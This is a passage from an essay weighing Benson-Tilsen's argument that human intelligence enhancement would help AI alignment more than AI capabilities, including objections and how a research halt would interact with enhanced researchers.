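Many of today's cleverest graduates work on making AI more capable, and enhanced people might do the same. Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that greater intelligence would help safety more than capabilities, because alignment depends on careful theory, while researchers can improve capabilities by trial and error. He also expects that cleverer researchers would see the danger more easily, and that ordinary researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who plainly understand AI better. If cleverer people also cured diseases and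 made everyone richer, there would be less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

The point about trial and error is strong if MIRI is right that alignment must succeed on the first critical try. The expectation that clever people will recognise the danger is weaker, because very able researchers already disagree about it and Benson-Tilsen admits that clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He set out the opposing reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) and wrote two months later that he still wasn't sure enhancement would lower the risk.

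A halt would answer part of this objection by making frontier research illegal. But a government that broke the agreement could employ enhanced researchers too. Cleverer researchers might need fewer chips, and a smaller number of chips would be harder for inspectors to find.
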